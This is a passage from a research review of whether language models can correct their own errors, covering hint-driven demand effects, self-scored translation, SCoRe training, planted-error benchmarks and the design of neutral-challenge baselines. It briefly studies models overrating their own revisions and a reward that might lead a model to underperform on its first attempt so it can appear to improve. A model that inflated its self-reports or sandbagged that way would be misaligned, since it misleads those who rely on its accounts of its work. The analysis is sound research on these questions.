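Many systems let the model decide whether its revision is an improvement. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) checked these judgments against outside measures. In the main experiment, six models translated 100 passages from each of four languages, including Yoruba and Armenian, into English. Each model listed the location, type and severity of the errors in its translation, and the researchers converted the list into a score from −25 to 0. The model then revised the translation, and the procedure kept the revision only if the model's own score for it was higher.

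Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations higher scores, but the translations did not improve on BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one. A graduate student who rated 50 of each model's translations before and after the ten rounds also found no measurable improvement. The table shows how far the models' scores for their own work exceeded the student's.

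| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |

One passage was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes, but GPT-4 wrote about four rats that had developed it. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this version −11. GPT-4's revisions changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but still said the rats had diabetes. By the second revision, GPT-4 gave its output a perfect score of 0, while the human rater still gave it −11.

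Xu and colleagues attribute the growing gap to "self-bias", a model's tendency to favour its own writing. The procedure would produce some of this growth even without such a bias. If a model's scores contain random errors, keeping only the revisions that score higher will favour those it happens to overrate, and the gap will widen with each round.

Orne observed that people expect a change between two tests, but such an expectation is a less likely explanation here. The model was given only the latest translation when it wrote its feedback, so it probably had no indication that it was marking a revision. Whatever the cause, a model's statement that its second version is better is not evidence of a gain.

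Some of the improvement was real. On a version of the concept task, GPT-3.5 used every concept in about 2% of its first texts and in about 20% by the fifth round. But the model's estimate of its coverage rose faster than its real coverage. The first texts also had many omissions to correct, and as in Self-Refine, a clearer first prompt might have prevented some of them.

### Scores from wrong answers alone

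Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected the wrong solutions that three models gave to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. To measure detection, Li asked, "Is the solution correct?" and required a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Li measured correction with a separate prompt: "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors."

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Called incorrect | Corrected, one round | Corrected, up to three rounds |
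|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Li concludes from these figures that models vary greatly in how often they detect their own errors, and that detection does not predict correction. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect but corrected 29%. Li also describes an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model corrects the smallest share of its mistakes.

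The detection scores may mostly reflect how readily each model says "incorrect". To measure sensitivity (d′), we would also need to know how often each model rejected its correct solutions. Suppose GPT-3.5 rejected 60% of them and Claude 3 Haiku rejected 1%. GPT-3.5's d′ would then be about 0.6 and Claude's about 1.1, making Claude the better detector despite its detection score of 10%. These false-alarm rates are invented, but the detection results don't rule them out.

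The correction prompt could also explain why Claude corrected more mistakes than it detected. It repeated the question and told the model to check each step, so Claude could have solved the problem afresh without first deciding that its old solution was wrong. Li similarly suggests that some models may correct errors "accidentally" by solving the problem again. A re-ask baseline would show how many of the corrections came from these fresh attempts.

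The paradox depends on very few cases. DeepSeek corrected five of its 30 wrong solutions, and three more corrections would have brought its rate level with GPT-3.5's. Li's 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5.

Li's explanation is that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic slips. This is plausible, and the small sample does not refute it. However, the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's reported shares (44%, 33% and 22%) cannot come from all 30 errors.

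We also can't tell whether any of the models would gain accuracy overall. GPT-3.5 made 45 corrections in the first round, but these would be cancelled out if it changed 14% of its 332 right solutions to wrong ones. DeepSeek made five corrections and had 470 right solutions, so getting about 1% of those wrong would cancel out its gain.

A stronger suggestion of error does not always raise the score on an error-only set. Li told each model that a particular step was wrong, choosing the step the model itself had guessed. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 16% and Claude's from 29% to 13%. (Li reports that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's rate rose, from five corrections to eight.) When the guess was mistaken, the hint could easily have distracted the model from the real error, so the content of a hint matters as well as its force.

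Like Li's test, *RealCritic*'s set of incorrect solutions and Hills's "Could you be wrong?" conversations cannot show how a model treats sound answers.

### What training changed

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work published up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a model corrected itself on general tasks under fair conditions when prompted with only its own feedback. They think the main obstacle is the feedback, since models can usually revise well when reliably told what is wrong. They make an exception for tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

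They also concluded that models can learn to correct themselves from large amounts of training data, often more than 100,000 examples. Their separate checklist for negative results requires strong review prompts. By that standard, a failure after the prompt "find problems with your answer" is also weak evidence, because a better prompt might have done less harm.

Kumar and colleagues published the most important training result a few months later. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. As the researchers say, the review prompt doesn't reveal whether the answer was right, but it does hint at an error and attribute it to a "lack of understanding of the question". The words "if any" soften the hint.

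Unlike most of the earlier studies, this one reports changes in both directions. The table gives them as percentages of all problems.

| Task and model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Code, untrained | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Code, Pair-SFT | 56.1 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
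| Code, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

In mathematics, the trained model's change in accuracy after revision was 15.6 points better than the untrained model's. Of those points, 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers and 14.4 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Training mostly taught the model not to abandon correct work after reading that it might be wrong. The reward encouraged this by heavily penalizing changes from right to wrong, and it gave an equally large bonus for the reverse. If the untrained model's losses were partly a demand effect, part of SCoRe's reported improvement comes from removing that effect.

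However, demand cannot explain the trained model's own gain of 4.4 points. On the 500 test problems, it corrected 29 wrong answers and spoiled seven right ones, a difference far too large to be chance. The result for code is even stronger, because the untrained model gained three points under almost the same hint, so training had no large loss to remove. SCoRe also nearly doubled the share of programs it repaired.

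A less obvious objection is that the reward might encourage a model to do badly at first so that it can improve. A comparison in the paper suggests that this was a minor problem at most. In mathematics, SCoRe's first answers scored 60.0%, against 61.8% for a version trained only to give good first answers. SCoRe's second answers scored 64.4%, which is 2.6 points higher than that version. This is a fairer estimate of what the review added than the 4.4-point gain over SCoRe's own first answers.

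Kumar and colleagues also accounted for the extra computation a second attempt requires. When the model generated 32 first attempts per problem, taking the most common answer improved accuracy by 7.4 points. With 16 first attempts and 16 corrections, the improvement was 10.5 points. But none of their main comparisons repeats the question without the hint. They also give only one review instruction for mathematics, so the trained model may have learned to handle that particular wording, and a blunter request could still mislead it.

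The SCoRe experiments also show how testing only on wrong answers can hide a method's failure. Pair-SFT, a simpler method, trains a model on wrong answers paired with right ones. On MBPP-R, a set of faulty programs written by a different model, it raised the repair rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When the models revised their own programs, and could also break correct ones, Pair-SFT lost 1.8 points while SCoRe gained 12.2. Unfamiliar mistakes in MBPP-R may account for some of the contrast, but the MBPP-R scores alone would have made the two methods look about equally good.

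Another method, STaR, trained the mathematics model only on its successful corrections. The trained model changed wrong answers to right ones on 5.4% of problems and right answers to wrong ones on 19.6%, and the second figure was higher than before training. It fell to 2.2% after the researchers added examples in which a right answer stayed right. A model trained only on successful corrections learns that the first answer is always wrong, and a prompt that describes the first answer as wrong conveys the same message.

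### The results side by side

The verdicts below concern the reported gain, so a hint that probably caused a loss elsewhere does not count as its explanation.

| Result | Review request | Answers reviewed | Spoiled right answers counted? | Control | Reported gain | What explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCI, eight question sets | "Find problems with your answer" | Wrong answers only, chosen with oracle labels | Only in the net scores in an appendix | First answers and step-by-step prompting | 1 to 13 points | Another flaw: oracle labels |
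| Reflexion, HotpotQA | Reflect on a failed attempt | Wrong answers only, chosen with oracle labels | No | Plain retry, and retry with the last attempt in view | 14 points with passages supplied | Another flaw: oracle labels, though reflection beat the retries |
| Reflexion, household tasks | Reflect after getting stuck | Attempts that stalled or ran too long | Not applicable | Restart without reflection | About 22 points | Neither: the game confirms success |
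| Self-Refine, using given concepts | "What concepts from the concept list are missing from the sentence?" | All first drafts | Only in the net score | First drafts from an unclear prompt | 9 to 30 points | Another flaw: weak first prompt |
| Self-Refine, mathematics | Specific, actionable feedback | All answers | Only in the net score | First answers | 0 to 0.2 points | No gain to explain |
| Self-Refine, dialogue | Specific, actionable feedback | All first drafts | Not applicable | Blind choice between drafts | Preference margins of 20 to 49 points | Unclear: first prompts may have been weak |
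| Self-scored translation | List errors by place, type and severity | All translations | Only in the net scores | BLEURT and one human rater | Higher scores from the model itself | Another flaw: the model marked its own work |
| Error correction on harder GSM8K problems | "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors" | Wrong answers only | No | None for asking again | 17% to 29% of errors corrected in one round | Unclear: re-solving may explain much of it |
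| Causal caution | "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships" | Cases where caution was always right | No case could reveal a false alarm | None for the request itself | 71% to 100% of responses recovered | Demand is likely: the request names the missing consideration |
| Pair-SFT, faulty programs | "There might be an error in the code above" | Wrong programs only | Not on this set | Same model before training | 12.5 points | Another flaw: error-only set |
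| SCoRe, mathematics | "There might be an error in the solution above" | All answers | Yes | Untrained model, other training methods and majority voting | 4.4 points, or 15.6 relative to the untrained model | Neither for the 4.4; demand may inflate the 15.6 |
| SCoRe, code | "There might be an error in the code above" | All programs | Yes | Untrained model and other methods | 12.2 points | Neither: most of the improvement came from extra repairs |

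## Do models correct errors when nothing suggests there is one?

If models changed their answers only to comply with a hint, they would stop improving once the hint was gone. Researchers have tested this by asking models to review answers using more neutral questions, and by planting errors in a model's reasoning without asking it to check anything.

### A yes-or-no check on trivia

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model each question with the answer it had given and wrote, "Verify your answer. Correct?", to which it had to reply Y or N. Finally, they showed it the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. None of this wording implies that the answer was wrong, though being asked to verify it may raise a little doubt.

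Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Roughly 310 wrong answers became right and 40 right answers became wrong, an estimate based on the reported significance test. The model chose words without random sampling, so the improvement did not come from chance differences between samples.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.67. The older models that Laban and colleagues challenged had a pooled d′ between 0.29 and 0.38, although on different tasks.

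The researchers also found signs that the model had assessed its answer before anyone asked it to. They trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activity at the line break between the answer and the request to verify it. Gemma processes text from left to right, so this activity could not depend on the request. Given one wrong answer that the model later rejected and one that it later accepted, the classifier correctly identified which was which about 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the model's stated confidence combined with the probability it had assigned to its answer.

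This activity can also affect the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the model's internal record of its answer on a sample of 1,000 questions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. When they restored the original activity at the line break alone, d′ recovered to 0.89. This is strong evidence that self-correction is not only compliance, because the assessment existed before the request. However, the assessment predicts what the model will say much better than whether the answer is right (correlations of 0.91 and 0.46).

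It is less clear how much of the gain in accuracy came from detecting errors. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, but it had just accepted 328 of those as correct. The first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers were free-form and often included it. The experiment also had no baseline in which the model was simply asked the question again.

Results on a second dataset, MNLI, suggest that the room to reason was not the whole explanation. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's second answer had to be a single label, which left no room to reason, but accuracy still rose from 71.6% to 73.9%. Some of that gain could come from answering again in a different format.

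### Would more doubt help?

Gemma accepted most of its wrong trivia answers. Whether a prompt that made it more likely to reject its answers would help depends on what it does after rejecting one. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time.

The table shows what this means for 1,000 questions, 755 of which the model gets right at first. It keeps d′ at 1.67 and compares Gemma's criterion, c = 1.34, with a criterion of 0.67. (The paper gives c as −1.34 because it counts accepting a right answer as a hit.) The calculation assumes that the model changes every answer it rejects and no others, and that every right answer it changes becomes wrong.

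| | Gemma's criterion (c = 1.34) | More doubt (c = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 245 | 75 | 139 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 755 | 11 | 50 |
| Net gain if a third of the rejected wrong answers become right | +14 | −4 |
| Net gain if all of them become right | +64 | +89 |

More doubt would help on yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer is enough to find the right one, but it would do harm on open trivia questions. If a model has a one-in-three chance of finding the right answer, the best criterion is about 1.33, which is almost exactly what Gemma's already was.

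These figures indicate only the direction of the effect. Gemma's actual gain was about 37 answers per 1,000, because it also replaced many wrong answers it had accepted. A presupposing prompt might change sensitivity as well as the criterion, as "find problems" seems to have done with GPT-3.5.

Gemma is not always so lenient. After the same request to verify its answers, it rejected 45% of its correct answers to MNLI questions whose correct label was "neutral". Its d′ on these questions was only 0.53, and pushing it towards more doubt would have made it reject even more correct answers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model needs a push towards doubt on one task just because it needed one on another.

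### Where a second look helps most

Stav and colleagues found gains on a wider range of tasks. They used logic formulas, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Logic formulas | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
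|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +30.3 | +8.6 | −1.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +18.0 | +3.2 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +14.1 | +11.7 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +22.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | +3.0 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

Only the BBEH critique prompt called for a neutral stance, and it allowed the model to report no errors. The HLE prompt instructed the model to identify flaws and did not offer the option of reporting none. Even on BBEH, the next message requested "a new, correct solution" and instructed the model not to mention that it was correcting a mistake. But it also included an instruction to keep the original logic if the critique had found no errors.

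The logic formulas provide the best evidence of error detection. The model had to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula held. One example had 19 variables and 40 clauses. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can go through the clauses one at a time. The review prompt included an instruction to do this and the option to declare the solution correct.

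Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 42 of its 57 wrong solutions and broke none of its 177 right ones. A model that was only complying with a hint would have broken some, though a needless change might occasionally do no harm because a formula can have several solutions. But the first prompt had not told the model to check each clause. Without a baseline that asked the original question again with this instruction, we can't tell how much of the gain came from reviewing the answer and how much from a better method.

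A similar problem affects BBEH, where the first prompt allowed only a short answer or a letter, while the revision prompt let the model think step by step. Stav and colleagues had two models rate BBEH's 23 subtasks, and found larger gains on those rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65) and on those rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). The first correlation fits error detection, but we would expect the second even if the model had only needed more room to reason.

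Neutral wording did not prevent false alarms either. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Haiku corrected 51 wrong answers but changed 53 of its 140 right answers to wrong ones. Some of those 53 may have been lucky guesses that Haiku abandoned when it reasoned through the question.

The HLE prompts avoid that problem because they gave the model room to reason from the start, but the changes do not look much like error correction. Haiku first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. After revision, it kept only five of those right answers and gained 22 others, for a net gain of five. Its second answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% of the time when the first had been wrong, so the model was close to starting afresh on each question. With so few right answers to lose, a model can make a net gain even if it revises right and wrong answers alike.

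Stav and colleagues also tested three word games, with review prompts that presented the model's move as another player's or agent's. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words on the board and away from others. The reviewing model could accept the proposed clue or override it. Haiku changed 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed between 38% and 85% of theirs, and all four improved.

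Giving Haiku the option to accept was apparently not enough to make Haiku use it. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt or the task needs adjusting. The prompt called the model "the CRITIC", which may have encouraged changes. In Hangman, where the prompt did not use that word, Haiku changed only 2% of its moves.

### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

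A stricter way to rule out demand is not to ask the model to check its work. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of a solution to a math problem. Another model then altered part of that text, such as a decimal point, an operator or a key phrase. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

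In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the figure in the altered solution was 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15. Without being asked to check its work, it then noted that the problem gave the figure as 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with and without a planted error. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

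| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
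| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

On GSM8K, the three smallest models rarely recovered from planted errors, the two larger conventional models recovered in over 40% of cases, and R1, a model trained to reason at length, nearly always recovered. Without planted errors, R1 solved 96.4% of the problems, so it can have abandoned a correct solution over a false alarm on at most 3.6% of them.

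These results show that models can correct errors without any hint from a user, but they probably overstate how well models find their own errors. As Silver and colleagues acknowledge, another model chose the alterations, and simple changes to a number or an operator may be easy to spot. The overtime error, for instance, contradicted a figure in the question. There is no such contradiction to notice when a model misunderstands the problem from the start.

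Recovery can also depend on writing style. QwQ recovered on 66.4% of GSM8K problems when it had written the original text before it was altered, but on only 24.0% when a different model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting its usual self-checks.

### The same error in a user's message

Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers in one set of 1,929 trivia questions, but only 31% of plausible wrong answers that the researchers attributed to "the candidate". This is not a fair test of whether Gemma accepts its own answers more readily, because its own errors came from questions it could not answer, while it could answer most of the others correctly.

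In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) made a fairer comparison by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the error appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. For example, the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1 and added that the answer was 3. Neither version included an instruction to check anything.

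The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models that had no special training in reasoning. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Questions | Error in the model's reply | Same error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
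| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns a blind spot, and measures it as the relative drop in a model's success rate when the errors are its own rather than a user's. The drop averaged 64.5%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, since the models could solve the same problems when the error came from the user.

The models usually corrected the user's wrong answer, which fits poorly with the simplest account of compliance, that a model agrees with whatever the user says. Still, a user who asks a question and then answers it may seem to be inviting a check, and the model has to respond in some way. After an error in its own reply, it can stop. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

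Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, but the word is also a hint, since it often comes before a correction. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Models are also much worse at correcting errors they make naturally. Tsui took wrong solutions that three small models had produced in other studies and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%. Some of the problems were very hard, but even without the two hardest sets, Llama-3.1-8B corrected only 12.4%. It corrected 65% of the errors planted in GSM8K solutions. Success with planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will find its own.

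Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most examples used to train ordinary chat models contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction, whereas examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset, it recovered from 36% of the errors planted in its own GSM8K solutions, up from 2%. As with SCoRe, this suggests that models can learn to correct themselves, although Tsui did not test how the training affected right answers.

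### Changing the label on a wrong claim

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and selected cases in which the model had failed to correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and to name and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong. In some conditions, they also put a copy of the false claim just before this request, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note from the system's memory.

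In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, an external label raised the rate of explicit rejection of the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. The table compares this rate with the share of correct final answers for two models on 30 arithmetic problems each.

| Where the false claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B: rejected claim | Right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B: rejected claim | Right final answer |
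|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a calculator's output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in system memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant. Without the extra copy, both models already reached the right answer in at least 70% of cases, usually without mentioning the false step. The labels had a much clearer effect on whether the models reported an error than on whether they got the answer right. Counting only explicit corrections would underestimate how often models recover, and might lead researchers to mistake better reporting for better reasoning.

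The extra copy also singles out one claim just before the model has to look for mistakes, which could be a hint. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning instead. Qwen rejected it in 23.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% with the memory label, so repetition alone does not explain the effect.

Chen and colleagues did not run the most important control, which is to repeat a true claim under the same labels. Without it, we can't tell whether the labels helped models recognise errors or made them more likely to reject whatever they were shown. Chen and colleagues point out that, in a separate test, models adopted false claims with an external label at most 3.3% of the time. They take this to suggest that relabelling a true claim would rarely cause a false correction. But a model that distrusted every external claim would also rarely adopt false ones.

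Another of their results shows that suggesting an error does not always make a model report more errors. Qwen rejected the false step 16.7% of the time originally, but only 3.3% of the time when they told it that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and never when they told it that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong. It tended to recalculate the answer without saying which step had been wrong. These prompts also left out the original request to name the error, which probably accounts for some of the fall.

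### Does reflection change answers or confirm them?

Reasoning models often check their work before giving a final answer, and this can change the result. Tsui found that Qwen3-14B, with errors planted in its own reply, reached the right answer 11.7% of the time in its ordinary mode and 84.3% of the time in its thinking mode. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, began its continuation with "Wait" after 72.5% of the errors planted in GSM8K solutions.

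Reasoning models vary in how reliably they correct errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 named and rejected the false claim in all 57 trials, regardless of how the claim was labelled. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning switched on, did so in 53.3% of cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 83.3% when a copy also appeared in system memory.

Reflection may confirm most answers in ordinary use and still be useful. If a model's first attempt is right 96% of the time, even a perfect checker will confirm 96% of its answers. Experiments with planted errors measure how often reflection changes wrong drafts, but the model might never have made those errors itself. They cannot show whether the model would catch a mistake caused by its own misunderstanding of the question, since the same misunderstanding may also mislead it when it checks.

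## How should a neutral-challenge baseline be built?

To measure how much of a change in accuracy comes from a hint, a researcher must send other requests about the same first answers and compare the results. Published studies have tried most parts of this design. *Confidence v.s. Critique* compared re-asking with a reassuring prompt and a doubting one. Zhang came closest to a full design, with one neutral instruction, two that encouraged the model to keep its answer (one more strongly than the other) and two that encouraged it to switch, but did not include a plain repetition of the question or report margins of error for the averages. A fuller design would combine these parts with others that have so far only been proposed: matched sets of wordings, a large enough sample of wordings, and planted answers in the model's own style.

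### Five arms

The researcher saves each first answer and tests it in five conditions, each in a separate conversation so that one request can't influence another.

| Arm | What the model sees | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | The question alone, in a new conversation | First answers | How much answers vary by chance |
| Re-ask | The question, its answer, and the question again | Fresh attempt | The effect of seeing its earlier answer and being asked twice |
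| Neutral challenge | The same, plus a request to judge the answer | Re-ask | The effect of being asked to judge |
| Presupposes an error | The same request, implying that the answer is wrong | Neutral challenge | The effect of hinting at an error |
| Presupposes correctness | The same request, implying that the answer is right | Neutral challenge | The effect of reassurance |

The fresh attempts should use as much computation as the review. In an example from *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), Self-Refine calls the model seven times over three rounds, so the fair comparison is the most common answer among seven independent attempts. The paper reports that Self-Refine and Reflexion lost to this kind of repeated sampling in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. However, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding an explicit critique stage improved revision in most settings, and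 presents this as a sign that critique does more than use extra tokens. Some gains were small, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AMC competition problems rose from 65.0% to 67.5%, which is one more problem solved if the set was the usual 40.

A two-step review leaves room for only one fresh attempt. Two answers can't form a majority, so the researcher should score the fresh answer alone. Fresh attempts also need a temperature above 0, because at 0 the model would mostly repeat its first answer. The other arms should use the same temperature.

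### Matched wordings

A prompt that a paper calls neutral may still be biased. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gives "that step looks wrong" as an example of neutral wording, while the instruction Zhang calls neutral favours keeping the answer. Liu and colleagues advise researchers to avoid both negative and positive phrases, including "find the problem" and "correct your answer".

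A safer method is to write the requests in matched sets, so that little changes within a set except the slant. For example:

| Presupposes an error | Neutral challenge | Presupposes correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain why your answer is wrong." | "Explain whether your answer is right or wrong." | "Explain why your answer is right." |
| "Show where your reasoning fails." | "Show whether your reasoning holds or fails." | "Show where your reasoning holds." |
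| "A reader marked your answer wrong. Check it." | "A reader will mark your answer. Check it." | "A reader marked your answer right. Check it." |

Every request, including the re-ask, should end with the same message, which repeats the question and asks for an answer in a fixed format. Otherwise a closing instruction such as "improve your answer" could bring the hint back into the neutral arm.

The neutral column can follow the neutral prompt in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which asks what kind of clause a contract contains and offers "Valid" or "Void". The paper's other prompts ask whether the clause is valid, or whether the model agrees that it is. Naming both options avoids favouring one, but their order can still bias the answer. In *Represented but misread*, changing the order of the options moved the criterion, c, by 0.78 on average, and sensitivity, d′, by only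 0.16. Half of the neutral requests should therefore say "right or wrong" and the other half "wrong or right".

The two slanted arms work like the opposite signals that de Quidt and colleagues sent to their participants. If the neutral request contains a hidden hint that is weaker than the open ones, then the share of right answers that an unbiased request would change (f) lies between the shares in the two slanted arms, and so does the share of wrong answers changed (h). The gain need not lie between the gains in those arms. A hint of error adds both repairs and losses, so the gain may be highest somewhere between the two slants.

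### More than one wording

An experiment with one neutral prompt and one presupposing prompt compares only those two prompts. To draw a conclusion about presupposing prompts in general, the researcher needs a sample of them. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark made the same point in 1973 about experiments that tested a few words and drew conclusions about language as a whole. He argued that the statistical analysis should treat the words as a sample, as it does the participants.

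Suppose that hinting at an error raises f by 10 points on average, but the effect varies between matched sets with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one set, the estimate of the average effect has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many questions the researcher asks. Six sets would lower that minimum to about 2 points.

Six is also the smallest number of sets with which a simple test across wordings can reach the usual 5% threshold. If the hint had no effect, f would be as likely to fall as to rise in each set, so the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. With five sets it would be 2 in 32, or about 6%.

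*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) tested three wordings of a review request, including one that invited the model to work through the problem again and one that limited it to two sentences. Three wordings are enough to show whether a result depends heavily on one of them, but too few to estimate how much results vary with wording.

### Planted answers

A model gets hard questions wrong more often than easy ones. If it also changes its answers to hard questions more often, it will seem to be detecting errors even when it hasn't identified any mistakes. Researchers can remove this confound by replacing the model's own answers with planted ones, so that each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

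*Confidence v.s. Critique* did this with multiple-choice questions. It gave the model each option in turn as its supposed first answer, then weighted the results by how likely the model was to have chosen that option, so every question provided evidence about both repairs and losses.

The planted wrong answers have to be believable, because obviously wrong ones could make a mediocre checker look excellent. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma's d′ was 1.67 when it judged its own trivia answers. When it judged answers from another source, d′ was 2.57 if the wrong answers were plausible and 5.08 if they were unrelated to the question.

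For questions that require reasoning, the researcher could plant the model's own solutions. *Confidence v.s. Critique* sampled ten answers to each such question from its open models. Sampling this way would produce both right and wrong solutions to some questions, and the researcher could use one of each. The two should be about the same length, because *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts that a longer record of reasoning makes a model judge more likely to reject sound work. The model answers these questions inconsistently, so its behaviour on them may not be typical. They are useful for comparing the arms, but the gain should be measured on natural first answers.

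### Scoring the answers

A scoring program usually marks an answer wrong if it can't find the final result in the model's text. Chen, Qu and Wang show how this can create a false gain. If a first answer runs out of space before stating its result, the program marks it wrong, and the review gives the model another chance to state it. This counts as a repair, although the model may have had the right answer all along.

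The researchers divided each gain into changes from one readable answer to another and changes in whether the program could read an answer. In 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, changes in readability generally had the larger effect. In five tests of much larger models, revisions between readable answers produced no net gain, even though scores rose by as much as 27.5 points. In eight combinations, repairing prompts that often led to cut-off answers changed the apparent effect of review from harm to benefit.

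Excluding unreadable answers does not fully solve the problem, because the review itself affects which answers are readable. Making the model finish every answer in a fixed format is better. When Chen, Qu and Wang applied this to text the models had already written, the gap between the total effect and the effect of readable revisions shrank by a median of 71%.

Every arm also needs the same rule for accepting a revision, because the rule can change the score. Zhang scored Qwen2.5-32B at 37.1% on GSM8K when following the model's decisions to keep or change each answer, but at 0% when reading the revised answers directly.

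If a person or another model grades the responses, the grader should not know which condition each one came from. Okumura scored 50 responses by hand without seeing the automatic scores, and the two sets agreed well. But all 50 came from the same condition, so Okumura knew the condition. Hiding the label may not be enough, since a response that opens with an apology reveals the request that came before it. The grader should see only the final answers, in random order.

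### What to report

For each arm, the researcher should report all four outcomes, along with f, h, d′ and c. They should also report how many wrong answers changed to different wrong answers, because h includes these changes.

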